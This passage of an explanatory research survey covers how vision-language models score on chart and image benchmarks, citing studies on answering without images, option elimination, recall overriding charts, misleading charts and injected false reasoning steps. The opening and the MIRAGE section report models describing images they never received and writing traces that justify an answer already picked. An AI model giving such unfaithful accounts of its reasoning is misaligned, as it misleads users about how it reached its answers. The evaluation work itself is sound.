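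The options can even change how a model describes the image in its trace. In one of their examples, "egg tempera" was among the options, and a model described a painting as having a matte finish and delicate colours typical of egg tempera. When "none of the above" replaced that option, the same model described the painting's texture as typical of oil paint. It seems to have picked an option first and then described the painting to match it.

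Other work on images supports this. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) altered parts of the traces of models that include pieces of the image in their reasoning, and found that the visual parts had little effect on the answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that models can reach correct answers through steps that don't match the image, and wrong answers through steps that do.

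A trace that rejects 41, 58 and 85 is good evidence that the model considered the options, but poor evidence that it read the June bar. The 62 in "the June bar reaches 62" could come from the chart or from the list of options. Asking the question without the options helps to separate the two, because a model that got 62 from the chart should still give a number close to it.

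## Answers found without reading the chart

A text-only test removes the image but keeps the question and options, so a model that still answers correctly hasn't read the figure. Li and colleagues saw GPT-4 pick an oil-price range without the line chart, then ran this test with GPT-4o on three chart benchmarks.

### GPT-4o with and without the chart

One of the three was VLAT, the 53-question test written for people. Another was VILA, which has about 1,100 four-option questions on 108 charts and copies VLAT's chart types. A language model wrote VILA's questions and options, and the numbers in its charts are random. The third was a set of 1,250 free-response questions from ChartQA. Li and colleagues asked every question with the chart and again without it, and sorted the results. The figures are percentages of all the questions:

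| Benchmark | Right with the chart | Right with the chart, wrong without it | Right both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 67.9 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| VILA | 67.8 | 21.2 | 46.6 |
| ChartQA | 84.5 | 68.5 | 16.0 |

The middle column shows how many questions GPT-4o needed the chart for. On VLAT, it needed the chart for about half of the questions it got right, and on VILA for less than a third.

Guessing accounts for some of the questions a model gets right both with and without the chart. A model that gets 67.8% right with the chart and guesses among four options without it will be right both times on about 17% of the questions (0.678 × 0.25). GPT-4o reached 46.6% on VILA, far more than guessing would produce. The excess is smaller on VLAT, where some questions have fewer than four options and are easier to guess. VILA also includes many questions about what a chart describes, and GPT-4o could answer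 most of those from the wording alone.

The VLAT score of 67.9% means 36 of 53 questions were answered correctly. When Li and colleagues asked each question 30 times, the average score was 57.6%, so the split in the table is only approximate. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on VLAT, and it needed the chart for only 20% of the questions.

### Four conditions and three ways to fail

A model can answer correctly without the chart by recalling facts or by using the options. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues also removed the context, meaning any name, year or product that might remind a model of facts it already knows. They changed the oil question to "What was the value range?" and removed the dollar signs from its options. In a treemap of website visitors, they replaced the company names with codes such as D1 and B1. Each question had four conditions, with or without the chart and with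 or without the context. GPT-4o answered every VLAT question 30 times in each condition.

Li and colleagues check the conditions in a fixed order and reject a question at the first failure:

- In Case 1, the model is right with neither the chart nor the context. It must be getting the answer from the options or from a habit, such as favouring middle values.
- In Case 2, recall helps. The model is right from the context without the chart, or it is right only when it has both and wrong with either one alone.
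- In Case 3, recall hurts. The model is right when it sees the chart without the context, and wrong once the context returns.

A question passes if the chart is enough by itself and adding the context changes nothing. It also passes if the model is wrong in all four conditions, so a question can pass even though the model can't read its chart. Passing therefore means that recall didn't distort the result.

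### The oil-price question again

The oil question fails the first check because GPT-4o, given only the four ranges with no chart or context, chose the correct one, 37.04 to 60.95, in 90% of its attempts. It explained that this range combines two of the others, so it was using the overlap between the options, not knowledge of oil.

Restoring the context raised GPT-4o's accuracy on this question to 96.6%, but adding the chart as well lowered it to 66.6%. With the chart but no context, accuracy was 46.6%. The distractor $35 to $65 probably explains much of the loss. Someone who misjudges the lowest point of the line as $36 and the highest as $63 can't easily choose between that range and the correct one, whereas the pattern in the options points to a single answer. A benchmark that reported only the 66.6% would make GPT-4o appear to read this chart fairly well, even though it scored higher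 without the chart.

### When recall rules out the right answer

Another VLAT question asks whether Apple, Huawei, Samsung or Lenovo has the smallest share of the smartphone market. In the original pie chart, it is Lenovo. GPT-4o was right every time when it had the company names, with or without the chart. When letters replaced the names, it was right only 27% of the time even with the chart, about what guessing would give, so its perfect score came from knowing the market.

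Li and colleagues then wrote a program, VLATForge, that keeps VLAT's questions, chart types and names but fills the charts with random data. In the new smartphone chart, Apple had the smallest share. These are GPT-4o's results on the two versions, in per cent:

| Condition | Real data (Lenovo is smallest) | Invented data (Apple is smallest) |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and context | 100 | 30 |
| Chart only | 27 | 100 |
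| Context only | 100 | 0 |
| Neither | 23 | 53 |

GPT-4o answered correctly 100% of the time when the slices of the invented chart were labelled with letters. With the real names it usually chose Lenovo, and in one response it wrote that, according to the pie chart, Lenovo had the smallest segment. The model could identify the smallest slice, but what it had learned about the companies overrode its reading of the chart. It had in effect eliminated Apple, the right answer, because Apple is known to sell a lot of phones. The 53% with neither chart nor context may only mean that GPT-4o tends to answer "A", which stood for Apple and came first in the list.

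The four conditions gave these accuracies, in per cent, averaged over whole benchmarks. The VILA and ChartQA rows come from samples of 50 questions each, and the VILA sample leaves out questions about what a chart describes.

| Benchmark | Chart and context | Chart only | Context only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT, real data | 57.6 | 55.2 | 42.7 | 37.4 |
| VLAT questions, invented data | 44.2 | 62.4 | 39.3 | 38.5 |
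| VILA | 52 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| ChartQA | 92 | 86 | 14 | 0 |

On the invented data, adding the context cut accuracy from 62.4% to 44.2%, only 5 points above GPT-4o's score without any chart. On the real data, average accuracy barely differed with and without the context (57.6% against 55.2%), but accuracy on individual questions changed greatly in both directions. The context raised accuracy on the smartphone question from 27% to 100% and lowered it from 93% to 3% on a question about the extremes of a coffee-price chart. Recall can therefore lead a model to wrong answers even when the chart shows real figures.

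The last column shows how much the answer options help a model that has neither the chart nor its context. In this condition, GPT-4o scored 37.4% on VLAT and 0% on the free-response ChartQA questions. Context raised the no-chart average on VLAT by only 5 points, although Li and colleagues emphasise recall. GPT-4o kept much of its no-chart score even when it wasn't told the chart's subject.

The VILA row is harder to interpret. Its data are random, so the model could not have memorized the figures, yet its score fell from 52% to 34%, or nine fewer correct answers out of 50, when Li and colleagues removed the context. They count this as Case 2. A simpler explanation for at least part of the fall is that removing the context makes a question vaguer, as "What was the value range?" is vaguer than a question about oil in 2015.

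Li and colleagues tried to reduce models' reliance on recall by adding an instruction to focus on the information in the visualisation. They reran the invented-data questions, where recall does the most harm, and the scores with and without the instruction didn't differ significantly (p = 0.395). They recommend replacing names and dates with neutral labels instead, though this doesn't work for every chart. For example, the states on a US map are recognisable even without labels.

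Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a separate study, *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* They gave GPT-4 and Gemini a modified version of VLAT, and both models scored below the general public and relied heavily on prior knowledge.

### Redrawing the chart with new data

Removing the chart can show that a model could have answered without it, but not that the model ignores the chart when it has one. A counterfactual chart, redrawn with changed data so that the same question has a new answer, tests more directly whether the model uses the chart.

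If someone redraws the visitor chart with June at 58 instead of 62 but keeps the options 41, 58, 62 and 85, a model that reads the bar will change its answer to 58. A model that picks the option nearest the options' average will still choose 62, because the options haven't changed. A model that rules out 41 and 85 and then guesses between 58 and 62 will be right half the time on each chart, so it will get both right one time in four. Ten redrawn charts would expose that model too, since it would rarely guess correctly on all of them.

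*Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to existing benchmarks, using free-response questions. It started from 440 questions about 321 charts in ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum. For each chart, GPT-5.2 wrote a data file and plotting code to reproduce the image, compared the result with the original and revised the code up to five times. People inspected the difficult cases and rejected charts that the code couldn't reproduce faithfully. GPT-5.2 then wrote one program to generate ten new sets of data for each chart and another to compute the correct answer from each set. The question stayed the same wherever it still made sense.

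Fifteen models answered each question on the original chart, on a redrawn chart with the same data, and on the ten charts with new data. The same-data version is a control, because redrawing could itself make a chart easier or harder. These are the average accuracies for the nine commercial models, which include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for the six open ones:

| Source and models | Original | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
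|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, commercial | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 |
| ChartQA, open | 83.1 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| *CharXiv*, commercial | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| *CharXiv*, open | 35.2 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
| *ChartMuseum*, commercial | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 |
| *ChartMuseum*, open | 27.5 | 26.7 | 23.5 |

With the new data, the commercial models scored 12 points lower on *ChartMuseum*, about 3 points lower on ChartQA and no lower on *CharXiv*. On *ChartMuseum*, GPT-5.4 fell from 70.4% to 55.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73.2% to 52.9%. The redrawn *CharXiv* charts were probably easier to see, because the originals often have low resolution. In a check of five OpenAI models on *ChartMuseum*, shrinking the redrawn images removed their small advantage over the originals.

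Jiang and colleagues also report that when a commercial model had answered the original *ChartMuseum* question correctly, it was right on only 57.9% of the new-data charts. Some of that fall has nothing to do with the data, since a model that was right once by luck may be wrong on a second attempt. The control, which keeps the data the same, helps estimate how much. Across all 15 models, a correct answer on the original chart was followed by a correct answer on the same-data version 78% of the time and on a new-data version about 55% of the time. So about half of the fall appears even when the data stay the same, and the new data account for the other half.

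Jiang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers that models gave after answering the original correctly into two kinds. A stale answer repeats the old answer, which is now wrong, and a noisy answer is a different wrong answer. For the commercial models, 9.4% of answers on ChartMuseum were stale and 32.7% were noisy, while only 0.5% on ChartQA were stale. The open models gave more stale answers on every benchmark, up to 15.8% on ChartMuseum.

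Stale answers are consistent with recall, and so is the reasoning behind them. A judge model scored, from 0 to 100, how far a model's reasoning about the new chart reused specific claims from its reasoning about the original. The reasoning behind GPT-5.4's stale answers averaged 89, compared with 59 for its noisy answers, and the gaps were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One chart shows the ages at which people do various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasts longest. Claude answered "Watching TV" for both the original and a new version in which that was wrong, and both times it described a bar that ran from early childhood to age 32.

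Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this proves memorisation. The new chart looked much like the old one, so a model that reads charts poorly could make the same mistake without having memorised anything. Noisy answers are also more than three times as common as stale ones among the commercial models, which suggests that misreading is the bigger problem.

New data can also make a question harder. In one *ChartMuseum* example, the model must name the month when a line peaks. The original axis has a label at that month, but in the new version the peak falls between two labels. GPT-5.4 worked out the unlabeled month, while the other models in the example chose a nearby label. People found the same-data charts about as hard as the originals for 138 of 142 questions, but they didn't check the new-data charts. Some of the 12-point drop on *ChartMuseum* may therefore reflect harder charts. Accuracy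 fell least on questions that depend on printed text. When new seat numbers in one chart changed the answer from 47 to 72, all the models in the example gave the new answer.

### Exam questions without their images

Tests that mostly use images other than charts help show how models find answers without looking. *MIRAGE* (2026) measures this by dividing accuracy without the images by accuracy with them. Averaged over six benchmarks of general and medical images, this ratio was above one half for every model tested, so the models got more of their accuracy from the text alone than from adding the images. They also described images they hadn't received and reasoned from those descriptions.

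For GPT-4o, the ratio of accuracy without the image to accuracy with it is 0.74 on VLAT (42.7% divided by 57.6%) and 0.15 on the ChartQA sample. Part of the gap comes from the format, because random guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, which would give a ratio of 0.43 for a model that scores 57.6% with the image, while blind guesses on free-response questions are almost always wrong.

Eliminating options is one way models answer correctly without the image. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from Korean civil-service, engineering and other exams. About 82% of its questions are multiple choice with one correct answer, and its images include diagrams, tables, charts and scanned text. Removing the images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5-Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. Those scores match the ones reported for the benchmark's hardest 627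 questions, so the test probably used that subset.

Researchers read the 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly without the image and described four recurring patterns. In some questions, the text contained nearly everything necessary. In others, the model could use general knowledge of the subject or rule out options. Sometimes the form of the options or numbers revealed the answer, or the question referred to a standard diagram that a student would have memorized. In some science questions, the conditions stated in symbols determined the answer, so the picture was only an illustration.

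Lee and colleagues don't say how many of the 60 fall under each pattern, so the list shows that elimination happens but not how often. Some of the 60 were probably lucky guesses. A model guessing at random on four-option questions would score about 25%, far above GPT-5-Mini's 9.8%. The hardest subset contains only questions that three other models got wrong, including GPT-5-nano from the same family, so many of its questions have wording that leads models to a wrong option.

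*ASTERISM* (2026), which examines questions about several images at once, gives an example of eliminating options without looking at the images. In a question with photographs, three of the options describe common kinds of spoilage, which leaves the fourth as the answer. Another question asks about a piece of code, and the text alone shows that the code prints nothing, because 200 isn't greater than 333. In both cases the rejections are sound and lead to the right answer, but they don't test the skill the images were meant to test.

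### How much the wording of the options adds

The largest measurement of wording clues comes from medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, studied 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images from six collections and gave 13 versions of open models different parts of each question. Average accuracy was:

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.1 |
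| Options only | 29.7 |
| Image and options, no question | 43.8 |
| Question and options, no image | 54.0 |
| Everything | 62.6 |

Adding the image to the question and options raised accuracy by less than 9 points. Most of the score came from the text, which in medicine often includes the patient's age, symptoms and history. Doctors also use such facts, so much of the text-based score reflects legitimate medical knowledge, but a score of 62.6% is still weak evidence of how well a model reads a scan.

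To find out which clues in the options matter, Wang and colleagues edited questions in pairs. They looked for questions in which the correct option was the longest, in which it alone named a location or direction, or in which the distractors used words such as "only", "never" or "all". GPT-5.4 then rewrote the options to remove the clue and kept the same correct answer. Seventeen versions of models answered the original and edited questions 20 times each. Negative numbers are accuracy lost, in percentage points:

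| Clue removed | Edited questions | Average | GPT-5.4 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.6 | −1.8 | −10.7 (Qwen3.5-2B) |
| Only the correct option names a place or direction | 101 | −4.8 | −0.5 | −8.1 (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| Distractors use absolute words | 101 | −3.5 | −1.4 | −7.1 (MedGemma-4B) |

Test-takers learn that a statement containing an absolute word such as "never" is usually wrong, and they eliminate it without checking. When GPT-5.4 softened such a distractor, the models chose it about 4 points more often, so they had been rejecting it partly for its wording. The length edits made one or two distractors longer and left the correct option alone, and the models chose the longer distractors 9.5 points more often. The photograph study from Virginia Tech found a much stronger preference for long options, but its differences in length were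 far larger. Length and absolute words can help on a chart test only when the options are statements.

These losses apply only to questions that had the clue. The correct option was the single longest in 1,664 questions, about 22% of the total. If removing the clue lowered accuracy on those questions by 6.6 points, the overall score would fall by about 1.4 points. The models scored 54% without the image, so wording clues explain only a little of that score. GPT-5.4's loss from the length edits was small enough that it could be chance. The estimates also depend on GPT-5.4's rewriting, which may have made distractors more medically believable as well as longer or softer. Human reviewers found that 142 of the 150 edited questions they checked were still medically valid.

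Wang and colleagues also selected and repaired 1,000 questions to make a harder test. The models scored 5.2% on it without the image and 12.3% with only the options. Removing clues from ordinary questions would lower scores only to the 20% to 25% expected from guessing, so the selection seems to have favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer. The models scored only 26.6% with the image, question and options, and slightly more, 28.5%, without the question text.

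## Misread charts and the loss of the right answer

A model that looks at the chart can still lose the right answer by misreading it. If it mistakes July's bar for June's on the visitor chart, it finds 85 among the options and eliminates 62, the right answer. The match seems to confirm the reading, but it only shows that the test writer included July's value as an option. On a free-response version, the model would still wrongly answer 85, but no option would have seemed to confirm it.

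When a model's reading of a chart matches an option, how strongly the match suggests the reading is right depends on where the distractors come from. Suppose a model picks the wrong bar on 10% of questions and otherwise reads perfectly. If the options always include the wrong bar's value, every reading matches an option, and 10% of the matched answers are wrong. If they include it only one time in ten, the reading matches a wrong option on 1% of questions and the right option on 90%, so about 1% of the matched answers are wrong. On the remaining 9% of questions, the reading matches no option, which gives the model a reason to look again. Good test writers often build distractors from likely mistakes, which removes that warning.

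### Marks that models can rank but not read

How often this happens depends on what kind of mark carries the number. Mukherjee and Ren (2025), in *EncQA*, tested nine models on 2,250 questions about 2,076 simple charts with synthetic data. The charts used six visual encodings, the properties of a mark that can stand for data: position, length, area, lightness, hue and shape. The questions covered eight tasks, some free-response and some with options. These are GPT-4o's scores on four of the tasks, in per cent:

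| Task | Format | Length | Position | Area | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one value | Free response, within 5% | 38 | 54 | 20 | 16 |
| Find the largest or smallest | Options | 99 | 93 | 96 | 100 |
| Work out the average | Free response, within 5% | 40 | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| Say which of two charts has the higher average | Two options | 98 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o always found the darkest or lightest circle, but it could turn a circle's shade into a number only 16% of the time. Area and lightness were hard to read because the model had to compare the mark with a legend instead of following it to an axis. Elimination should therefore work best on questions that require only a ranking.

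The free-response scores are even weaker than they look. Mukherjee and Ren drew the data from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A model that always answered "50" would be within 5% of a single value about 38% of the time, and within 5% of the average of five values about 74% of the time. GPT-4o did no better than that on length and worse on area, lightness and every kind of average.

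Some mistakes were systematic. One task asked which category had an unusual number of marks. The models were nearly always right when that category had too few marks and nearly always wrong when it had too many, so they scored about 50% overall. Asking for a reasoning trace didn't help. A model with this bias consistently eliminates the right answer on about half the questions, so repeating a question wouldn't reveal the error.

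The models in *EncQA* date from 2024, and size alone didn't reliably improve their results. GPT-4o had scored 85.7% on ChartQA. To explain the gap between the two benchmarks, Mukherjee and Ren went through the 1,250 human-written questions in ChartQA's test set and found that 81% could be answered from text printed on the chart.

### Where a correct reading gets lost

A wrong number in a reasoning trace doesn't always mean the model failed to see the mark. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) traced how a value read from a chart passes through three open models. Their test set, FUGU, has 768 scatter plots, each with 1 to 16 points. Every point has its own combination of colour and shape and whole-number coordinates between 0 and 8. The models had to count the points, give the position of one, measure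 the distance between two, find an extreme value and calculate the mean.

The best model, InternVL3, scored 69.3%, and the other two scored about 55%. All three always counted a single point correctly and never counted 16 correctly. LLaMA-3.2 and InternVL3 often wrote down the points' coordinates and then calculated from them. When asked only to list the coordinates, LLaMA-3.2 was 91% accurate on the simplest plots and 20% accurate on the most crowded ones. It could therefore calculate correctly from misread coordinates and still get a wrong answer.

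Two further experiments examined seeing and reasoning separately. In the first, the researchers put the true coordinates into each model's reasoning. Scores rose substantially for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, which had listed coordinates badly, and hardly changed for InternVL3, which had already listed them well. In the second, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered the position of every point with 100% accuracy from each model's visual encoder, but were less accurate on its language model.

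Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main fault is in how information passes between the two parts. They also caution that a probe shows only that the information is present, since the model may not use it in that form. Other problems remain. After training on 100,000 similar examples, the models still scored only 78% to 86%. For questions about overall patterns such as correlation, on plots with up to 128 points, supplying the true coordinates made every model worse.

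Misreading a chart does more damage when a question has several steps. *ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) splits each of 200 main questions into 4 to 10 smaller ones. One main question asks for the difference between the most popular sport and the two least popular ones combined. A model has to read 30% for soccer, 15% for tennis and 10% for swimming, then subtract the sum of the last two from the first, which gives 5. Misread values were the most common source of later errors among the twelve models in the main experiment. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the misread values with the true ones would have fixed 70% to 95% of the errors in steps such as calculating and comparing.

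*ChartR* also has four altered copies of each chart. Three add blur, noise or a watermark, and the fourth removes the printed numbers but keeps the axes and marks. These are four newer models' scores on the main questions, in per cent, with answers marked right if they fell within 5%:

| Model | Original chart | Blurred | Printed numbers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.5 | 91.5 | 86.0 |
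| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5 | 88.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0 | 72.5 | 46.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.5 | 62.0 | 38.0 |

The blur was milder than the strongest blur in *Losing the Plot*, and it made little difference. Removing the numbers halved Gemini's score. GPT-5 mini and Gemini looked equally good on the original charts, but only GPT-5 mini could answer most questions from the marks alone.

### What models' explanations get wrong

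*Do MLLMs See What We See?* collected 1,060 answers from four larger models to the reVLAT questions (VLAT's questions with redrawn charts). Of these, 309 were wrong: 135 from GPT-5, 71 from Gemini 2.5, 67 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 36 from Qwen3-VL. The study used the explanation that came with each wrong answer to sort the errors into eleven types, in four groups: misunderstanding the question, misperceiving the chart, drawing a bad inference from a correct reading, and self-contradiction.

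The paper gives a full breakdown only for Claude. On pie charts, where Claude scored 46.7%, and on stacked bars, most of its errors were misread values. On line and area charts, bad inferences and contradictions made up a larger share of its errors. In one type of bad inference, a model reads one value as 79 and another as 60, then concludes that the first is smaller.

The paper's worked example is a bar chart of internet speeds in Asian countries. The question asks how many countries are slower than South Korea, and the answer is 8. Claude read South Korea's bar as about 14.5 megabits per second, then listed ten countries as slower, including China and Vietnam, both of which it had read as 16.8. It wrote that it would recheck, then answered 11. Without China and Vietnam, its list has exactly eight countries, so its readings were good enough to find the right answer.

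This may have happened because the prompt asked for the letter first and the explanation afterwards, so Claude had probably settled on 11 before it listed any countries. Because the explanations came after the answers, the faults that the eleven types describe may not have caused the wrong answers.

### Misread arrows

A model can also reach a wrong option by following a diagram's arrows backwards. Suppose a food web has arrows from grass to rabbit and from rabbit to fox, and the question asks what eats the rabbit. A model that reads the arrows backwards gets grass. If grass is an option, the wrong reading has an exact match, as 85 did on the visitor chart.

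Most models would still answer "fox", because background knowledge rules out grass eating rabbits. This knowledge can hide a misread arrow on any diagram that shows familiar facts. Hou, Giledereli and colleagues tested this in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (2024), with questions about synthetic and real diagrams. The models could identify and reason about the objects in a diagram, but were much weaker on the relationships between them. The researchers traced much of the models' apparent success with relationships to background knowledge. Elimination based on that knowledge fails when a diagram shows something unexpected, such as a food web from an invented ecosystem.

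### Distractors built from the misreading

Misleading charts make the problem easier to study because the test writer knows in advance which mistake a reader is likely to make. In *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) built the largest multiple-choice test of this kind, Misleading ChartQA. Its 3,026 questions cover ten chart types and 21 kinds of misleader, or deceptive design choice. One real example is a chart of COVID-19 cases in Georgia whose bars were sorted by height instead of date, so infections seemed to be falling.

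Four visualization experts started with 155 questions, 122 of them from earlier tests for people. GPT-4o varied the data, the code that drew the chart and the wording to produce 4,263 new versions. Twenty doctoral students in data visualization rejected 29% of these, corrected about 61% and approved the other 10% unchanged. Each question has four options: the correct answer, one distractor that matches the false impression the chart gives, and two ordinary distractors.

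A truncated axis shows how the matching distractor works. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) uses a bar chart of home sales, which rose about 5%, from 15,509 in 2015 to 16,303 in 2016. If the vertical axis starts at 15,000, the bars have heights of 509 and 1,303, so the second is about 2.6 times as tall as the first.

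Suppose a question asks how much sales rose, and the options are "about 5%", "about 25%", "about 150%" and "they fell". A model that compares the bars' heights works out

$$\frac{1303 - 509}{509} \approx 1.56$$

and finds that "about 150%" fits. It rejects "about 5%" because the second bar is clearly much taller, rejects "about 25%" for the same reason, and correctly rejects "they fell". The model has measured the bars accurately. Its mistake was to treat their heights as proportional to sales, and that one mistake both removed the key and supplied a matching option. A model that reads the axis gets roughly 15,500 and 16,300, and chooses 5%.

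Chen, Song and colleagues report testing 24 models, 22 of which appear in their main results. They ran the models on about 30% of the questions. These are the average shares of answers, in per cent, overall and for four kinds of misleader:

| Questions | Key | Misleading distractor | Other two distractors, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| All misleaders | 37.6 | 35.0 | 27.4 |
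| Unusual scale direction, such as an inverted axis | 25.4 | 63.0 | 11.6 |
| Cherry-picked data | 33.0 | 50.9 | 16.1 |
| Unsuitable scale range, including truncated axes | 29.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 |
| Unsuitable aggregation | 56.2 | 9.1 | 34.8 |

On average, the models avoided both ordinary distractors 73% of the time. When they did, they chose the key 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two remaining options. These averages are consistent with elimination helping until two options are left and then no longer helping. Individual questions may differ, since a model could choose the key every time on some and the remaining distractor every time on others.

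The pattern is clearest with inverted axes, where the models avoided the ordinary distractors 88% of the time but then chose the misleading option over the correct answer by about five to two. The results for truncated axes are less clear, because that category also includes stretched scales and uneven intervals, and the models often chose an ordinary distractor there. On stacked area charts, plain misreading was the larger problem. The models chose the misleading option only 14% of the time and one of the two ordinary distractors 58% of the time.

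These scores come from models whose prompt warned them that the chart might be misleading. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), which analysed more than 16,000 responses to 1,600 original and misleading charts, found that even advanced models were often misled without such a warning. Asking for a reasoning trace didn't help on Misleading ChartQA, where accuracy averaged 37.1% with one and 37.6% without. The best model, InternVL3-78B, scored 50.0%. People average 39% on CALVI, the earlier test of misleading charts, but its questions are different.

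Chen, Song and colleagues also tried a two-stage method, in which a model first marked the suspicious parts of the chart and then a model answered using both the marked and the original chart. They describe this as a consistent improvement, but the average rose only to 39.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 34.3% to 25.0%. About 70% of the errors that two of the strongest models made with this method began with marking the wrong part of the chart. Tonglet and colleagues found that it helped to redraw the chart without the distortion or to answer from its data table. Both approaches remove the false impression before the model sees any options.

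### Whether models catch a false step

A misreading would matter less if models went back to the chart and corrected it. Lyu, Shi and Wang tested this in *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) by putting a false statement into the reasoning of ten open models. They used 1,000 questions about photographs, 1,000 human-written ChartQA questions and 1,000 mathematics problems shown as images. The models answered in their own words.

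For each question, the researchers wrote one sentence that got a single visible fact wrong, such as the value printed on a bar, and worked out which wrong answer would follow from it. They placed the sentence at the very start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue with the image still available. As a control, they used a sentence that stated no fact and only announced a careful look at the image. They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly both without any added sentence and with a true one, so every model could read the fact in question. The averages are in per cent:

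| Material | Right after the control sentence | Right after the false statement | Gave the answer the false statement implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3 | 49.8 | 46.0 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 19.8 |
| Mathematics | 93.6 | 77.6 | 14.3 |

On charts, the models recovered from the false statement about two thirds of the time, with rates from 38.7% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 98.5% for Gemma-4-26B. Recovery was lower on photographs, probably because a wrong colour is as believable as the right one, whereas a false chart value contradicts the number printed beside the mark. Recovery may therefore also be lower on charts without printed numbers.

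False statements were easier for the models to check against text than against images. Replacing each chart with its data table raised average recovery from 69% to 79%, although two of the ten models did worse. For photographs, switching to text raised recovery from 50% to 86%. Phrasing the false statement as the model's own observation, with an opening like "Looking at the image", lowered recovery further for almost every model.

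Lyu and colleagues found that the models that adopted a false claim still attended to the right object in the image but almost never questioned the claim in their reasoning. Forcing more attention onto the image didn't fix this, and telling the models to check made them reject true statements as well. Training them on examples of recovery helped, even with a wording they hadn't seen in training.

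These figures may overstate how well models correct their own mistakes. The researchers chose facts that each model could read, so a second look would have exposed the error. When a model misreads a bar by itself, it may misread it again on a second look. The experiment also had no answer options. If a trace began with "the June bar reaches 85" and 85 was one of the options, the match would probably make the model even less likely to recheck the chart, though nobody seems to have tested this.

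### Correct steps, wrong answers and the reverse

Some models give a wrong answer even though they can read the values and do the arithmetic. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated 1,077 test questions from ChartQA charts, each asking a model to compare, add or subtract two values. For every question, they asked five open models to do three separate tasks: extract the two values from the chart, solve the problem from the true values without the chart, and answer directly from the chart.

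Qwen3.5-9B extracted the values correctly 88.1% of the time and solved 99.5% of the problems when given the true values, but it answered only 65.6% correctly when it did both at once. It passed both separate tests on 268 of the questions it got wrong when answering directly, or 72% of those errors. Across the five models, this share ranged from 40% to 76%. Passing Qwen3.5's own extracted values to a second step raised its accuracy to 90.6%.

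These shares don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because the questions followed a template and the direct answers were short and mostly came without written reasoning. On 443 human-written ChartQA questions, the same failure accounted for 23% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct errors and 13% of Molmo2's.

The researchers then trained the models to write down the values before answering. This repaired 90% to 99.6% of the failures, but some right answers now followed wrong values. Depending on the model and the form of training, 2.7% to 6.3% of the correct answers on the ChartQA questions came with at least one wrong value. On a harder mixture of tasks, the range was 6.9% to 18.2%. In one example from that mixture, the model had to rank three groups of objects by size and name the middle one. It miscounted one group, but not by enough to change the order, so its answer was still right.

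A model can misread a chart and still answer a comparison question correctly, just as it can when the options are widely spaced. A model that reads June as 70 and July as 85 will correctly say that July had more visitors, and its score will not reflect that it misread June. Checking the intermediate values, as *ChartR* also does, catches such errors.

More reasoning made Qwen3.5 worse on the original ChartQA benchmark. It scored 86.7% when it answered directly, 78.6% with a prompt to reason step by step and 75.1% in its built-in thinking mode. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to keep the direct answer unless there was good reason to change it. Their method, Parallax, gets one direct answer and one reasoned answer from the model. If they differ, a version of the model trained to choose between them picks one, using the chart and the question. This raised accuracy to 91.4%.

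In effect, the last step is a two-option question, and the model can often answer it without reading the chart. With the image removed, Parallax still scored 90.3%, keeping about three quarters of the gain. The model sees a label marking which answer came from the reasoned route, and reversing that label cut the number of corrected errors from 125 to 16. The image mainly helped Parallax keep direct answers that were already right. It overturned 6 of them with the image and 37 without it.

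## Confidence, refusal and the scoring of guesses

A misreading would do less harm if the model also became less confident, because users would then know to check. Shin and colleagues call the models they tested on damaged charts overconfident because they kept offering plausible explanations that the charts didn't support. Their judgement is based on the models' wording, but other researchers have measured confidence or tested whether models decline questions that a chart can't answer.

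### Measuring confidence

The simplest measure is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model for a number such as 80% along with its answer. Option probabilities come from inside the model. Before it writes a letter, it gives every possible letter a probability, and the probability of the chosen letter serves as its confidence. Agreement requires no access to the model's workings. The tester asks the same question several times and takes the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, define it over $R$ runs as

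$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}[a_r = a^*]$$

where $a_r$ is the answer from run $r$, $a^*$ is the most common answer, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The simulated reader with a standard deviation of 5 on the June bar picks 62 in about 64% of runs, which is its agreement rate. A model that reads July's bar instead in every run always answers 85, so its agreement rate is 100% even though its answer is wrong.

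### Calibration error
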